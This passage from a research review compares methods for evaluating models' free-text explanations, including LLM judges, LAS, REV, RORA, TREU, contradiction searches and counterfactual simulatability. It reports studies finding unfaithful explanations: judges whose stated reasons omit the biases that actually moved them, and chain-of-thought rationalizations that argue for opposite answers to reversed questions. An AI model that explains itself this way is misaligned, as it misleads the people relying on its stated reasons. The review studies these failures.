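| Auto-J | 0.12 |

The other three are language models trained to judge generated text of many kinds. The filter, trained on a few thousand explanations of NLI items, did better than all three. But those models have only 8 to 13 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether the filter would beat the strongest current models. Yang and colleagues also had people rate only explanations of correct predictions, so we don't know whether the filter would reject a fluent explanation of a *wrong* label, which is where the models in the image study failed.

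A correlation of 0.48 is too weak for close comparisons between models. People gave two of the thirteen models almost identical average ratings (0.679 and 0.678 out of 1), while the filter scored them 0.42 and 0.52. The filter might also have favoured models trained on examples it had helped select. Yang and colleagues checked this by selecting the examples with Themis instead, and the filter's average score hardly changed (0.303 compared with 0.307).

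Results for larger judges are mixed. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three of them with a user study and found no significant correlation. However, its highest correlations were about 0.5, similar to the filter's, and the reported p-values imply that each rests on only 12 data points. The disagreement among the judges is more informative, since two of them gave very similar ratings for trustworthiness (r = 0.86), while the third's ratings were unrelated to either. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.69 with people, but for explanations such as rankings of important input features, which leave less room for persuasion than free text.

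Some judges are better at assessing form than content. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), a language model and two experts graded explanations of hints in a logic tutoring program. The model's scores for consistency and clarity were close to the experts', but its scores were too high for how well the explanation justified the step and related it to a subgoal. On subgoals, the model's scores averaged 2.47 out of 4, compared with 1.66 for the experts. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) used GPT-4o to check the structure and attributes of explanations but not to judge their overall quality, because models tend to favour their own output.

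Judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested whether a model kept its verdict when an answer became longer without becoming better. Its consistency was about 74% normally and 83% when it reasoned before answering. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that verdicts also shift with the stated author and date of a text, but judges rarely mention either in their written reasons and cite the quality of the content instead. Those reasons are free-text explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

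## LAS and REV: scoring an explanation by the information it adds

Researchers can measure how much an explanation helps a reader instead of asking a judge for an opinion. A model predicts the label from the input alone, then again with the explanation added, and the improvement is the explanation's score. This method doesn't need a gold explanation, so a good reason that no annotator thought of can still score well. The main difficulty is label leakage, which LAS and REV handle in different ways.

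### LAS: a simulator and two groups

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, start from simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict a model's output. They replaced the person with a "simulator", the language model T5, which predicts the output of another model, the task model. During training they sometimes hid the input and sometimes the explanation, so the simulator learned to predict from both or from either alone.

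If the simulator finds the right output from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Hase and colleagues then calculate the gain G within each group, which is the simulator's accuracy with the input and explanation minus its accuracy with the input only. LAS is the plain average of the two gains:

LAS = ½ (G_leaking + G_non-leaking).

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the simulator's accuracy from 60% to 100%. The other 20 lower it from 60% to 55%. The raw gain is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 5 = 31 points, but LAS is (40 − 5) / 2 = 17.5 points.

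So LAS reduces the influence of leaking explanations without removing it. In the example, the score is well above zero even though the non-leaking explanations made the predictions worse. Weighting the leaking and non-leaking groups equally also gives a small group a lot of influence. The simulator could recover the label from about 97% of the human e-SNLI explanations, so each non-leaking explanation counted about 32 times as much as a leaking one.

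The non-leaking group also includes explanations that point to a different answer, because an explanation belongs to it whenever the simulator predicts wrongly from the explanation alone. One CoS-E question asks when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". The worker's explanation, "being able to use", is one of the wrong options. The simulator predicted the right answer without this explanation and the wrong one with it.

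Hase and colleagues scored human explanations from e-SNLI and the first version of CoS-E, and explanations from four systems built on T5. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of the explanations | LAS on SNLI | LAS on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| System that explains every possible answer, then chooses one | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 |
| System that explains first, then answers | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
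| One model that answers, then explains its answer | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| One model that answers and explains separately | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 |

The system that explained every possible answer did about as well as people. The model in the last row wrote its explanations without access to its own answer, and the explanations that did not leak that answer tended to mislead the simulator. BLEU scores did not track LAS scores.

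Three of the researchers checked the simulator by playing its role on 600 items. Their scores for individual explanations correlated only moderately with the simulator's (0.29). Of the 159 explanations that helped the simulator, only 50 also helped the researchers. In most of the other cases, the explanation made no difference to them, often because they could already predict the output from the input.

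Crowdworkers' quality ratings did not follow LAS either. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the label. Good explanations usually lead to the answer, so this result is less damaging to LAS than it sounds, but it means LAS cannot replace people's ratings.

### REV: a comparison with an empty explanation

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares each explanation with an empty one that merely joins the question and the answer. When the question is where mushrooms can be kept fresh, the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For NLI, it joins the two sentences by stating their relation, as in "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach."

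They trained two evaluator models to predict the label, one from the baseline alone and the other from the baseline plus the explanation. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two evaluators give to the label:

REV = log₂ p(label | explanation, baseline) − log₂ p(label | baseline).

If the label's probability is 0.6 with the baseline and 0.9 once the explanation is added, the explanation contributes log₂(0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.58 bits. An explanation that adds nothing scores zero, and one that lowers the label's probability scores below zero. REV captures such changes even when the predicted label stays the same, which a count of correct predictions would miss.

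| Average REV | Human explanations | Explanations by T5, given the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| ECQA | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| CoS-E | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| e-SNLI | 0.08 | 0.01 |

QuaRTz consists of questions about how quantities relate, such as whether a box of feathers is lighter than a box of bricks. Its "explanations" are general statements, for instance that a denser substance weighs more for the same volume. Sun and colleagues chose it for their experiments because these statements do not leak the answer. The high REV scores for QuaRTz and ECQA, and the low one for CoS-E, are consistent with other studies' findings about these datasets.

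Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI score to explanations that follow a template, such as "A implies B". Another possible cause is the baseline, which for NLI has to express the relation between the sentences, and that relation is the label. If an evaluator gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 from the baseline alone, an explanation can add at most log₂(1 / 0.95) ≈ 0.07 bits.

Multiple-choice questions have a different problem. The baseline sentence contains the answer, but the evaluator does not see the options and has to work out which words are the answer. An explanation that repeats those words probably helps the evaluator identify them, even if it explains nothing. One generated explanation for why old pictures are in an attic was "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept." It scored 0.34, although it is almost exactly the kind of empty sentence that should score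 zero.

For 230 ECQA questions, crowdworkers rated how much information explanations from four sources added. REV ranked the four sources in the same order as the workers, whereas LAS reversed two of them. LAS also gave high scores to the empty baselines. However, matching the order of four averages is little evidence that a metric can judge single explanations. For 250 explanations written by GPT-3, Chen and colleagues report that REV matched people's judgments of whether the explanation supported the answer 80% of the time. If people judged that most of these explanations did, a measure that was always positive would also have matched most of their judgments.

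### Leaks that both measures miss

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested LAS and REV on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation for that question lists relevant facts, including that horses are bigger than people. Jiang and colleagues either added "The answer is True" to the facts or used that sentence alone. A good measure should give the facts the same score with or without the added sentence, and give the sentence alone a low score.

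Their own measure, RORA, tries to remove the leak before scoring:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Because it is too simple to follow reasoning, the words it relies on are probably leaks.
2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible label.
3. An evaluator trains on all the rewritten versions, with a penalty that pushes it to ignore whatever differs between them.
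4. The score is the gain in the log-probability of the label over a model that received only the question.

| StrategyQA explanation | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Human facts | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| Human facts plus the answer | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The answer only | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Question restated with its answer | −0.01 | 0.04 |

REV scored the bare answer higher than the human-written facts. LAS could not score the two versions that stated the answer, because its formula divides by zero when every explanation leaks the answer. Crowdworkers also rated explanations from four language models for the same dataset. Their ratings of individual explanations correlated at 0.36 with RORA and at 0.05 with REV.

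REV did better on ECQA, where it scored the human explanations well above the bare answers (0.28 compared with −0.01). ECQA's answers differ from question to question, so the evaluator cannot learn one phrase that always signals the same label. RORA scored ECQA's human explanations at 1.30, CoS-E's at 0.40 and questions restated as statements at 0.33. By that measure, the average CoS-E explanation is only slightly better than a restated question, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that most CoS-E explanations add no background knowledge.

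### Explanations that people reject but models can use

Yao and colleagues measured helpfulness more directly and did not adjust for leakage. They trained one model without explanations and another with them, and tested the first model both ways. Their score, TREU, adds two gains:

TREU = (A₁₁ − A₀₀) + (A₀₁ − A₀₀).

A is accuracy. The first subscript shows whether the model had explanations in training (1) or not (0), and the second shows whether it had them at test time. The table gives results for T5. The task in the ComVE dataset is to pick which of two sentences goes against common sense.

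| Dataset | No explanations (A₀₀) | Only in the test (A₀₁) | In both (A₁₁) | TREU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% | 0.591 |
| CoS-E, second version | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% | 0.197 |
| CoS-E, first version | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 0.133 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% | −0.157 |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% | −0.284 |

People had rejected most of the explanations in the second version of CoS-E, but giving them to T5 in both training and testing still raised its accuracy by 19.5 points. For BART, another language model, the gain was 25.7 points. As with the first version, some of the gain probably comes from explanations that give away the answer.

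The negative score for e-SNLI is even less informative about quality. It comes entirely from the middle column, where a model trained without explanations received one with every test item. Its accuracy on neutral pairs fell by more than 40 points. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation confused the model and advise annotators to avoid counterexamples. This would be bad advice for NLI, because "not all churches have cracks in the ceiling" is a natural way to explain why a pair is neutral. After training with such explanations, the model handled them well.

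LAS, REV and TREU all rank CoS-E above e-SNLI, although people had rated the e-SNLI explanations much higher. This is probably because the three measures depend on how much room the model has to improve. T5 already labelled 90.7% of the e-SNLI pairs correctly, so explanations could add at most 9.3 points. They added 7.4, removing 80% of the errors, while those in the second version of CoS-E removed only 50%. Hase and colleagues warn that LAS scores from different datasets are not directly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty, and the same applies to REV and TREU. Comparing CoS-E with ECQA is safer because both explain the same questions.

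### A score for one particular reader

All these scores also depend on the model that does the predicting. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa-Large, the LAS of the human e-SNLI explanations fell from 4.31 to −1.09, with a margin of 2.69. Retraining with a different random seed also changed some results. The worst system scored −15.83 on SNLI in the first run and −4.66 in the third. REV was steadier in that four different evaluators ranked the sources of ECQA explanations in the same order, although their estimates of how much information each source added differed.

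This dependence is part of REV's definition. REV builds on V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of models can extract from a text. If a model already encodes the fact that air escapes from a ball with a hole in it, an explanation stating it adds nothing. If a scorer gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 without the explanation, the explanation can add at most about 0.01 bits, however good it is. As scorers get stronger, CommonsenseQA explanations would therefore appear less informative, even though they would remain just as useful to a child who did not know the facts.

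Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) responded in *FRAME* by scoring explanations with a simulator that had no pretraining. They tested how much a simulator gained from the most revealing "explanation" possible, the task model's answer. On e-SNLI, a simulator trained from scratch gained 55 points, while one with the usual pretraining on large amounts of text gained 9, presumably because it could already predict most answers from the two sentences.

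In a version of this test with people, five annotators predicted a model's answers to 50 CoS-E questions, first in plain English and then with every letter replaced by the next one in the alphabet, so "hello" became "ifmmp". Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 52 points in English and by 72 in the cipher, where their general knowledge helped little.

A scorer without prior knowledge isolates what the explanation contributes, but no one would write an explanation for a reader like that. REV and RORA should give a bare answer a score near zero. Chan and colleagues instead required a measure to give it the highest score, because nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself. They acknowledge that a bare answer reveals very little about how a model or a person reasoned, and they conclude that future work should go beyond measures of this kind.

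Newer simulators have not removed the problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), four language models were given explanations of a classifier's earlier decisions and predicted how it would label new texts. Half of the classifier's labels in the test were wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would match only 50% of them. Yet on several datasets, simulators given only the task description and the category names matched more than 70%. They must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors, probably because the same texts were hard for both to classify.

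Explanations, including free-text ones, added only small gains with three of the simulators, and the pattern was reversed with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1" to stop the simulators from solving the task themselves. Among explanations built from concepts, the one that then scored best simply revealed which category each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation of this kind as a baseline in every comparison, testing more of the classifier's errors, reporting results for several simulators and choosing tasks that the simulators cannot easily solve alone. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger simulators might use explanations better but would also need them less.

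It is also unclear how well automatic simulators represent people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to measure simulatability and reached the same broad conclusions with DeepSeek-R1, but two models can agree because they share knowledge that many people lack.

### Informative but false

None of these measures tests whether an explanation is true. Chen and colleagues searched a general knowledge base for sentences that contained the correct answer and scored them with REV as if they were explanations. For a question about where to put a car near one's house, the human explanation, that a driveway is a place near the house where a car can go, scored 0.48. The sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43. REV did give such sentences a lower average score than human explanations (0.26 compared with 1.14), but evidently because they were less relevant, since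 a false sentence about driveways and cars scored nearly as high as a true one.

LAS can also reward a false explanation. In one example, the question was where John found his old water hose, which was near his car. A system chose "garage" and explained that a garage is the only place where one can find old water hoses. The explanation is false, but it changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right, so it earned the highest possible score for a single item.

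REV is designed to measure how much an explanation supports whichever label the model chose, so a false explanation that supports a wrong answer can also score well. Chen and colleagues applied REV to reasoning that GPT-3 and LaMDA wrote before answering CommonsenseQA questions. LaMDA's reasoning supported its answers as well as GPT-3's did, with an average score of 0.99 compared with 0.92, even though LaMDA answered only 59% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 77%.

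## A test for contradictory explanations from one model

LAS and REV score explanations one at a time, so a model could give contradictory explanations for two answers and still score well on both. Camburu and colleagues, in *Make Up Your Mind!*, developed an automatic search for such contradictions. They tested it on the best explainer from the e-SNLI experiments, the explain-then-predict system with attention.

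### How the search works

The premise of one test item is that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. The search has four steps:

1. The model labels and explains the original pair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", it chose entailment and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside."
2. A program writes statements that should contradict this explanation. It deletes "not" or "n't" if the explanation contains either, and it moves the key words into a pattern that belongs to another label. Here "X is Y" became "X is not Y", which gives "Snowboarding is not done outside."
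3. A second network works in reverse. It reads the premise and one of the contradictory statements, then writes a hypothesis that might lead the model to produce that statement. It proposed "The guy is outside."
4. The model labels and explains the new pair. If its explanation matches a statement on the list word for word, the search has found a contradiction. The model chose contradiction and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

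The two labels also conflict, since anyone who is outside in the snow is outside.

The test keeps the premise the same because many explanations describe a particular scene. "There is a dog in the image" and "There is no dog in the image" conflict only if they are about the same image.

Step 2 relies on the label-specific patterns that most e-SNLI explanations follow. The resulting statements can be clumsy, as when "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep". This did little harm, because the reverse network had learned to write hypotheses like those in the dataset and usually produced sensible ones anyway. Only 2.6% of the test items had neither a negation nor a known pattern.

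### 443 contradictions, and none by hand

Starting from 9,824 test items, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs. Many of these repeated the same two explanations with a different hypothesis, which left 540 distinct pairs. Camburu and colleagues read 100 of them and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. Most of the others repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." This gives the estimate

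0.82 × 540 ≈ 443 pairs, and 443 / 9,824 ≈ 4.51%.

With a sample of 100, the true number of realistic pairs could plausibly be between about 395 and 475. One test item can produce several pairs, so the 4.51% is not the share of test items with a contradiction.

Exact matching makes the count a lower bound on the contradictions the model can produce. If the model had answered "Snowboarding happens indoors", the contradiction would not have been counted. But the bound holds only if every statement on the list is a real contradiction, and some are not. For "Dog is a type of animal", the list includes "dog is not the same as animal", but both statements can be true. The published check of 100 pairs covers only whether the hypotheses were realistic.

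Camburu and colleagues also looked for contradictions by hand and found none. They read the explanations for the first 50 test items, then groups of explanations that mentioned the same thing, including 20 about women and all 16 about snowboarding. Finally, they tried hypotheses that other researchers had written to confuse NLI models. The model handled these well, generating "Not all birds are a swan" when the premise mentioned a bird and the hypothesis a swan, and "A swan is a bird" when the two were swapped.

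So contradictions are rare among the explanations a reader would normally see. The snowboarding contradiction appeared only after the search generated a hypothesis that was not in the dataset. People who rate explanations one by one have almost no chance of noticing such contradictions.

### What a contradiction proves

According to Camburu and colleagues, a contradiction means that one of the explanations misreports how the model reached its prediction, that the model used a faulty process for at least one of the inputs, or both. The contradiction alone is not enough to tell which.

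Two faithful explanations can contradict each other. Suppose a model is given a picture of a dog. When asked whether there is an animal in the picture, it answers yes, because there is a dog. When asked whether there is a husky, it answers no, because there is no dog. The model may have detected the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second, in which case both explanations accurately describe an unreliable process.

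The snowboarding case is also unresolved. The system predicts the label from the explanation alone, so "Snowboarding is not done outside" did produce the label. But the labelling network may have used only the word "not", and we don't know why the first network generated that explanation.

Later papers sometimes draw a stronger conclusion. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) states that if a model's behaviour conflicts with its explanation, the model must have used other reasoning to reach its answer. That does not follow when the explanation is for one input and the conflicting behaviour is on another, because the model may have reasoned as stated on the first input and differently on the second.

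Finding no contradiction proves even less, since a model can give the same false account every time. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that many tests presented as tests of faithfulness have this limit. These tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they measure only whether the outputs are consistent.

Contradictions can also arise by chance, because a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). Researchers can check for this by repeating each question. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) does so and uses a judge model to sort the answers into compatible groups. It reports that models fine-tuned on narrow data contradict themselves. People can be inconsistent too, as when VariErr annotators rejected their own earlier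 explanations.

### A faster search and a partial remedy

The original search depends on patterns collected by hand for each dataset. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) replaced these patterns with general rules and ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. Their program adds or removes a negation, swaps an adjective or adverb for its opposite, or replaces the last noun with an unrelated one, such as "plant" for "human". For CoS-E, they kept the question and the correct answer and changed the wrong options.

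On WT5-base, a small version of the WT5 model, the old search found contradictions for 2.19% of the e-SNLI items and took ten days. The new search found them for 12.88%. It took 40 minutes because it tried about 88,000 statements instead of 24 million.

Jang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a program looks up facts about the things mentioned in the premise or question and adds them to the input before the model answers. In the table, quality is the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the remedy. CAGE is the model that Rajani and colleagues trained on CoS-E.

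| Model and dataset | Quality | Items with a contradiction | With added facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NILE, e-SNLI | 0.80 | 3.13% | 2.42% |
| WT5-base, e-SNLI | 0.76 | 12.88% | 11.45% |
| CAGE, CoS-E | 0.43 | 0.42% | 0.11% |
| WT5-base, CoS-E | 0.55 | 0.95% | 0.84% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations do not necessarily mean fewer contradictions, because on CoS-E WT5-base beat CAGE on explanation quality but contradicted itself more often. The first version of CoS-E has 950 development questions, so WT5-base contradicted itself on nine questions and CAGE on four. On e-SNLI, where the counts are much larger, the model with the better explanations had fewer contradictions. These results barely support the conclusion, though it may still be right.

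The remedy worked in one published example. For one hypothesis, WT5-base had generated the explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike, and for another, that it is not. Given the added fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, it generated the first explanation for both hypotheses. In another example, a family feels ocean waves lapping at their feet, and the program added the fact that feet have fingerprints. The model then generated the explanation that the waves imply the family is at the beach and, for the opposite hypothesis, that the waves imply they are not. It seems to have copied each hypothesis into the pattern "X implies Y".

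Jang and colleagues report that the remedy prevented 58% of the contradictions and that 20% of those found afterwards were new, so the total should have fallen by nearly half (0.42 / 0.80 ≈ 0.53). But the success rates on e-SNLI fell by 23% for NILE and 11% for WT5-base. These rates are probably the better measure because they count every affected item, and they show a modest improvement.

Automatic detection also produced some false alarms. One pair published as a contradiction is "Some dogs implies multiple dogs" and "Some dogs implies not many dogs", but three dogs are both multiple and not many.

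The same kind of attack works on models that answer questions about images. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) reports that small edits to the input often led such models to give inconsistent explanations, and that adding relevant knowledge reduced the problem.

### Training a model to be consistent

Researchers can also train the model instead of adding facts to its input. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) created training data for this in two steps in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*. GPT-4 took a question and its explanation and wrote related questions that the explanation could answer. Claude 2 then answered them in line with the explanation. For example, if the explanation for why sparrows can fly is that all birds can fly, the consistent answer to whether penguins can fly is yes.

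That answer is false, but the instructions told the model to follow the original explanation even if its claims were wrong. One worked example in the prompt states that omnivores can use chopsticks and concludes that pigs can use them.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on these data. They measured how often its answers to related questions matched what a reader would expect from its explanation, using a language model in place of a human reader. Consistency rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others.

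Average accuracy also rose slightly despite the training on false but consistent answers, though it fell by about three or four points on three of the seven new datasets. When the Llama model generated its own training data for one dataset, consistency improved by 4.4% and accuracy dropped by 5.4%.

A model can become more consistent by changing either its explanations or its answers. Chen and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, the untrained model supported its answer about a television series with the sweeping claim that shows are typically cancelled after three seasons, and training made the explanation more precise. In the second, the explanation gave the release dates of two films and barely changed with training, but the model's answers to related questions now agreed with it. Changing the answers to match the explanation is an improvement only if the explanation was true.

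*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a broader form of the problem. It rewards a model when the model's description of its own behaviour predicts what it does in another context. For instance, a model that describes itself as refusing requests involving cultural discrimination should refuse an actual request of that kind.

### Reversed questions

Large language models can reason about far more than pairs of captions, and researchers no longer need a reverse network to find inputs that expose a contradiction, because they can swap the two things a question compares. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions this way, comparing things such as the locations of two places or the release dates of two films. The swap reverses the correct answer, so a model that gives the same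 answer to both questions must get one wrong.

One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, this time because places on different continents cannot be compared meaningfully. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

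To rule out chance, Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- The version it usually got wrong was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

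| Model | Pairs that met all three conditions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |

Models that reason at length before answering generally did better, but newer models did not always beat older ones, as with the two Sonnet models. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

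The rates also depend heavily on how carefully the questions are written. In earlier versions of the study, they ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%. They fell to between 0.04% and 13.5% after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

Arcuschin and colleagues interpret these cases as rationalization, in which a model leans towards an answer and then constructs an argument for it. They found traces of this leaning in the models' internal states before the reasoning began. But they acknowledge that a change of wording may instead lead a model to recall different facts, which would resemble the case of the dog that the model detects only once.

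In 52% of the typical model's contradictory pairs, the facts changed but the argument did not, so many of the contradictions could arise because the model recalled different facts each time. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but changed its argument, which differences in recall cannot explain.

### How vagueness hides contradictions

Contradiction tests miss underspecified explanations because a vague statement conflicts with very little. A model can give "A woman is a person" as the explanation for both an entailment and a contradiction without contradicting itself. A model that explained every answer with "Rivers flow through valleys", one of the worst explanations in CoS-E, would have a contradiction rate of zero.

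Detailed explanations carry more risk. Suppose an explanation makes *k* independent claims, and each has a probability *p* of conflicting with something the model writes elsewhere. The chance of at least one contradiction is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If *p* is 2%, an explanation with one claim has a 2% chance of a contradiction, while one with six claims (about the number of facts in the average ECQA explanation) has an 11% chance. A model can therefore lower its contradiction rate by making fewer claims, even if each claim is no more reliable.

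Short explanations also give a tester less material for finding contradictions. Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, built a system that turns an explanation into follow-up questions. In one example, a model had to say which of two guests at a charity dinner was giving. It wrote that one guest was donating items and therefore giving them, then chose the other guest. The system generated the question "Is donating items giving?" Human judges rated the system's questions from 0 to 4, with high scores for questions that could expose a contradiction. For the two best versions of the system, the rating rose by more than half a point with each extra sentence in the explanation. The test used only 20 original questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

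Chen and colleagues checked whether models could score higher on their measure by writing shorter or longer explanations. They found no correlation between length and consistency on any of the seven new datasets. This suggests that changing the length doesn't help, but a long explanation can still be vague. Their measure also covers only how often answers match a reader's expectations, not how many questions the explanation lets the reader answer.

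The reversed questions provide more direct evidence. With a limit of 1,024 tokens for reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score of all, with 2 contradictory pairs (0.04%). With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it had about 12 (0.25%). But with the lower limit, it gave at least one answer that amounted to "unknown" on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the higher limit. It also gave such an answer in about 80% of the pairs on which it contradicted itself with the higher limit. There are very few contradictions to compare, but these results suggest that the model's best score came partly from declining to answer.

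Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, measured this effect in four small models, using yes-or-no answers rather than explanations. They asked whether a set of premises entails a conclusion and whether it entails the opposite. If P and Q are the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions, the size of the contradiction is

v = max(0, P + Q − 1).

A model that assigns a probability of 0.3 to both gets a perfect score of zero, even though it has accepted neither. Qwen2.5-3B had an average contradiction of 0.025, but took a clear position on only 7.4% of the 204 problems. TinyLlama took a clear position on 79.4% and contradicted itself to some degree on every problem. Mohammad and Hasan recommend reporting how often a model takes a clear position along with how often it contradicts itself. Taking few clear positions isn't always a fault, since the correct answer to some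 of their problems is "uncertain".

Another option is to use a measure that gives vague explanations no credit. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, studied models that decide whether a review is truthful or deceptive. They show that GPT-4 offered "use a lot of positive language" as a reason for either label. Their measure, PEX, compares the model's odds for its prediction *a* over the opposite label before and after it reads the explanation *e* of input *q*:

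PEX = log [p(a | q, e) / p(not a | q, e)] − log [p(a | q) / p(not a | q)].

An explanation that fits both labels equally well leaves the odds unchanged and scores zero. A score below zero means the explanation made the model less confident in its own prediction. This happened with 85.6% of the explanations for Mistral, 75.4% for Llama 2 and 61.7% for Yi-1.5.

Zhao and Daumé conclude that these explanations are unfaithful, but the input format may explain part of their result. They had fine-tuned the models to label reviews without explanations, and the models were already accurate. If a model's confidence falls from 99% to 97% because the extra text is unfamiliar, the score is about −1.1, even though the predicted label stays the same. Scoring irrelevant text the same way would show how much of the result comes from the format.

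They also trained the models to prefer explanations with high PEX scores. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points, although Mistral's average for hotel reviews stayed below zero. Other models that learned from the new explanations predicted the original model's labels on new reviews up to 9.7 points better than models that learned from the old ones. The models made these predictions without seeing any explanation, so the gain cannot come from explanations that gave away the label.

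## Counterfactual tests: can a reader predict the model from its explanation?

An explanation that fits every answer contradicts none of them, but it also doesn't help a reader predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether explanations help readers make such predictions. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer related questions. The researchers put those questions to the model and compare its answers with the reader's predictions. They call this property counterfactual simulatability. LAS measures a different kind of simulatability, in which the reader predicts the answer to the original question and the explanation may simply give it away.

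In one example, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer yes to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", but it answered no. The explanation is coherent and factually correct, but it misleads the reader about how the model will answer a related question.

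### Precision and generality

Some questions remain open after an explanation. From "all birds can fly", nothing follows about whether bats can. Chen and colleagues set such questions aside and calculate two scores from the *n* questions that the explanation settles. If h(q) is the answer the reader infers for question *q* and m(q) is the model's actual answer, then

precision = (number of settled questions with h(q) = m(q)) / n

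generality = 1 − (average similarity between two settled questions).

They measured similarity in three ways. The simplest, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring common words such as "can".

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and we ask it the same about penguins, ostriches, sparrows, owls, bald eagles and golden eagles. It answers all six questions correctly, so it says no for penguins and ostriches. The scores then depend on which explanation it gave for eagles:

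| Explanation | Questions settled | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All birds can fly" | 6 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 | 0.70 |
| "Eagles can fly" | 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 0.50 |
| "Some birds can fly" | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The first explanation is misleading because the reader wrongly expects the model to say that penguins and ostriches fly. "Eagles can fly" misleads nobody, but it is underspecified. It lets the reader predict the model's answers only to the two questions about kinds of eagle, so its perfect precision means little. Reporting both scores distinguishes a misleading explanation from an underspecified one.

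Generality is an imperfect guide to underspecification, though, because it measures how varied the settled questions are, not how many there are. An explanation that settles two questions on unrelated subjects can score higher than one that settles twenty similar ones. The share of questions settled is a more direct measure. In the 2023 study, it was 59% for one task and 79% for the other, even though the language models that wrote the questions had seen the explanation.

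### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Chen and colleagues used StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions and the Stanford Human Preference dataset, in which a model picks which reply to an online post people preferred. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their answers either before giving them (chain of thought) or afterwards. Each explanation got ten follow-up questions for StrategyQA and six for the preference task.

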